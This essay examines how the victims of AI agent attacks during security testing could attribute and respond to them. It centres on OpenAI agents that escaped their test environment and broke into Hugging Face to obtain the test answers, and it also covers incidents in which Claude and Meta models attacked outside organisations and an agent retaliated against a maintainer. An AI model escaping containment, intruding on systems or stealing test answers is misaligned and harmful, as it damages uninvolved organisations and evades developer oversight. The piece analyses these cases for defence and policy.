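Far more capable agents attacked Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it used only internally could find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards. Working as many agents at once, the models escaped their closed test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

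The agents went from a first foothold to control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

Hugging Face eventually had a detailed record of the attack. A summary of its investigation, which the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, states that the company did not know which model had powered the attack. It could have been a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or one that anybody can download.

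Hugging Face used AI to analyse the logs. Safeguards on commercial models blocked the attack data because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, but it did not identify the source, because OpenAI, which did not know that it had attacked anyone, held the records that could confirm it.

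| Date in July | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9–13 | Suffers the intrusion, then detects and stops it | Does not notice that its agents are attacking another company |
| 16 | Discloses the attack without knowing the source, and reports it to the police | |
| 17 | | Asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its own data |
| 19 | | Receives an alert about its test agents but sees no connection |
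| 20 | Replies that it has already replaced two of the stolen credentials | Finds Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and asks the company to replace them |
| 21 | | Announces that its models were responsible |

The matching credentials suggested that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face said its evidence also included the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that OpenAI had found its agents using.

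The server name was a good clue but weak evidence on its own, since an outside attacker could have broken into OpenAI and worked from there. The match with OpenAI's files was much stronger evidence because those files came from a separate investigation. The logistics firm would need the same kind of outside check.

A 72-hour clock would have been too short. Hugging Face recorded the agents' last action at 14.14 UTC on 13 July, so the 72 hours would have ended on 16 July, the day it announced that it did not know which model was responsible. The companies made the connection four days later, but some of the details were still wrong. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes a correction on 30 July, in which Hugging Face clarified that the researchers who maintain the test had played no part in OpenAI's use of it.

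### Whom an instant counterattack would have hit

An automatic system at Hugging Face would have traced the attack to a machine that belonged to neither OpenAI nor its agents. The agents worked from a rented computing environment at Modal, a cloud company. In a statement to Reuters, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Modal's technology chief said that a customer had left the environment open, which let anyone on the internet run code there. Modal's platform was not compromised. The customer was careless but had attacked nobody, and was in much the same position as the hospital.

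In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the incident. They relayed traffic through one, stored data in another, and only read from the other two. The agents had found the passwords or keys exposed on the internet. They also passed information through public websites for sharing text and taking screenshots. A system that struck every address in the logs would have hit several unrelated businesses and their customers before it reached OpenAI.

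Acting quickly would have had some value during the attack. Disabling the environment at Modal might have interrupted the attack and done little damage to the customer. Hugging Face could have asked Modal to do this, which would have been interception. But the agents were using many short-lived environments and could move their control channels between public services, so disabling one machine might have gained very little time. Hugging Face ended the intrusion through containment, by closing the flaws, rebuilding the affected servers and replacing the stolen credentials.

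It also obtained some of the agents' logs from the environment at Modal, during what the summary of its investigation calls a "counter-intervention". The summary does not state whether the customer or Modal had agreed to this. Without permission, it would have been a hack-back, even though it was meant to stop the attack and produced valuable evidence. An automatic system that wiped the machine could have destroyed those logs.

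Suppose instead that Hugging Face had trusted the server name and struck OpenAI on 17 July. It would have hit the right company, but OpenAI still thought it was a customer whose data might have been stolen, so it would have seen the strike as unprovoked. If OpenAI had its own automatic system, that system could have struck back, and each company would have had records showing that the other attacked first.

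The strike would also have given both companies a reason to say less. OpenAI identified its own role by asking Hugging Face about the credentials and getting a frank answer. If Hugging Face had just broken into a customer's servers, it would probably have had its lawyers reply instead.

A mistake could have been even more serious depending on where the model came from. Schneier thinks the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. On 16 July, Hugging Face could not rule out that such a model was responsible. Even identifying the model as Chinese would not have shown who was running it, because anyone can download the leading Chinese models and run them anywhere.

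OpenAI had told its agents to solve a security test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Even perfect attribution would not have found anyone who ordered the attack, and there was no human decision to attack that the prospect of retaliation could have changed. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

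A penalty might still have made OpenAI more careful. On 27 June its staff traced suspicious network activity to agents taking the same test and decided they did not need to stop the run. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over an internal system. They fixed the flaws they knew about and restarted the tests two days later. OpenAI admits that some early signs could have led to a faster response, and staff who feared a heavy penalty might not have restarted the tests. This is a good argument for penalising developers for such attacks, but a court can do so after the facts are known. Schneier asks why the United States is not prosecuting OpenAI under its computer crime law, though that could be difficult because the law focuses on deliberate conduct.

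### Victims who noticed nothing

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations, in incidents going back to April. The company had found all three incidents by 24 July and contacted the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

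Automatic retaliation would not have helped the victims, because it depends on detecting an attack. They learned that they had been attacked, and by whom, from Anthropic, whose model was responsible. If they could have punished Anthropic immediately, the company would have had less reason to search its records and tell them.

In one of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that it believed was part of a simulation. A security company's automatic scanner downloaded and ran the package, and Claude then used the collected credentials to get further into the company's systems. Claude had not known the company existed. Even an investigator who identified Claude as the culprit might reasonably have concluded, wrongly, that it had set out to attack a security firm.

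Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that a Meta model exploited a flaw in another company's service after a setup error gave it internet access. Meta and Anthropic were both working with Irregular, a security-testing company, which said that the same problem with its test environment led to both incidents. A victim tracing the traffic might therefore have reached only Irregular and had trouble telling which developer's model had attacked it. Responsibility was also shared, since Anthropic attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

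### How often this happens

These incidents show that an agent can attack someone's reputation over a routine refusal, and that a victim can have a detailed record of an attack without knowing who was behind it. They do not show how common either event is.

Of these accounts, only Anthropic's review gives the total number of runs examined. It found six runs that reached real organisations among 141,006 in which Claude could have obtained internet access, or about one in 23,500. This rate comes from one company's security tests, in which the instructions were to attack and the usual safeguards were off, so it can't be applied to agents that handle customer orders. None of the six runs involved retaliation.

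There is no comparable figure for retaliation by agents like MJ Rathbun, because nobody has published how many agents have had their work rejected or how many then attacked the person who rejected it. Shambaugh has a blog and wrote about his case in detail, but a maintainer without an audience might have deleted the agent's comment and told nobody. Some maintainers may also have given in and accepted the code, which would give them even less reason to speak up.

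Public cases are also a poor guide to what happens when one agent attacks another, because companies have little reason to report exchanges between their own software and someone else's. The Hugging Face incident is a partial exception. OpenAI credits Hugging Face's security agents and staff with detecting and stopping the intrusion by OpenAI's agents. The security agents contained the intrusion but did not counterattack, so the case doesn't show how OpenAI's agents would have responded to a counterattack.
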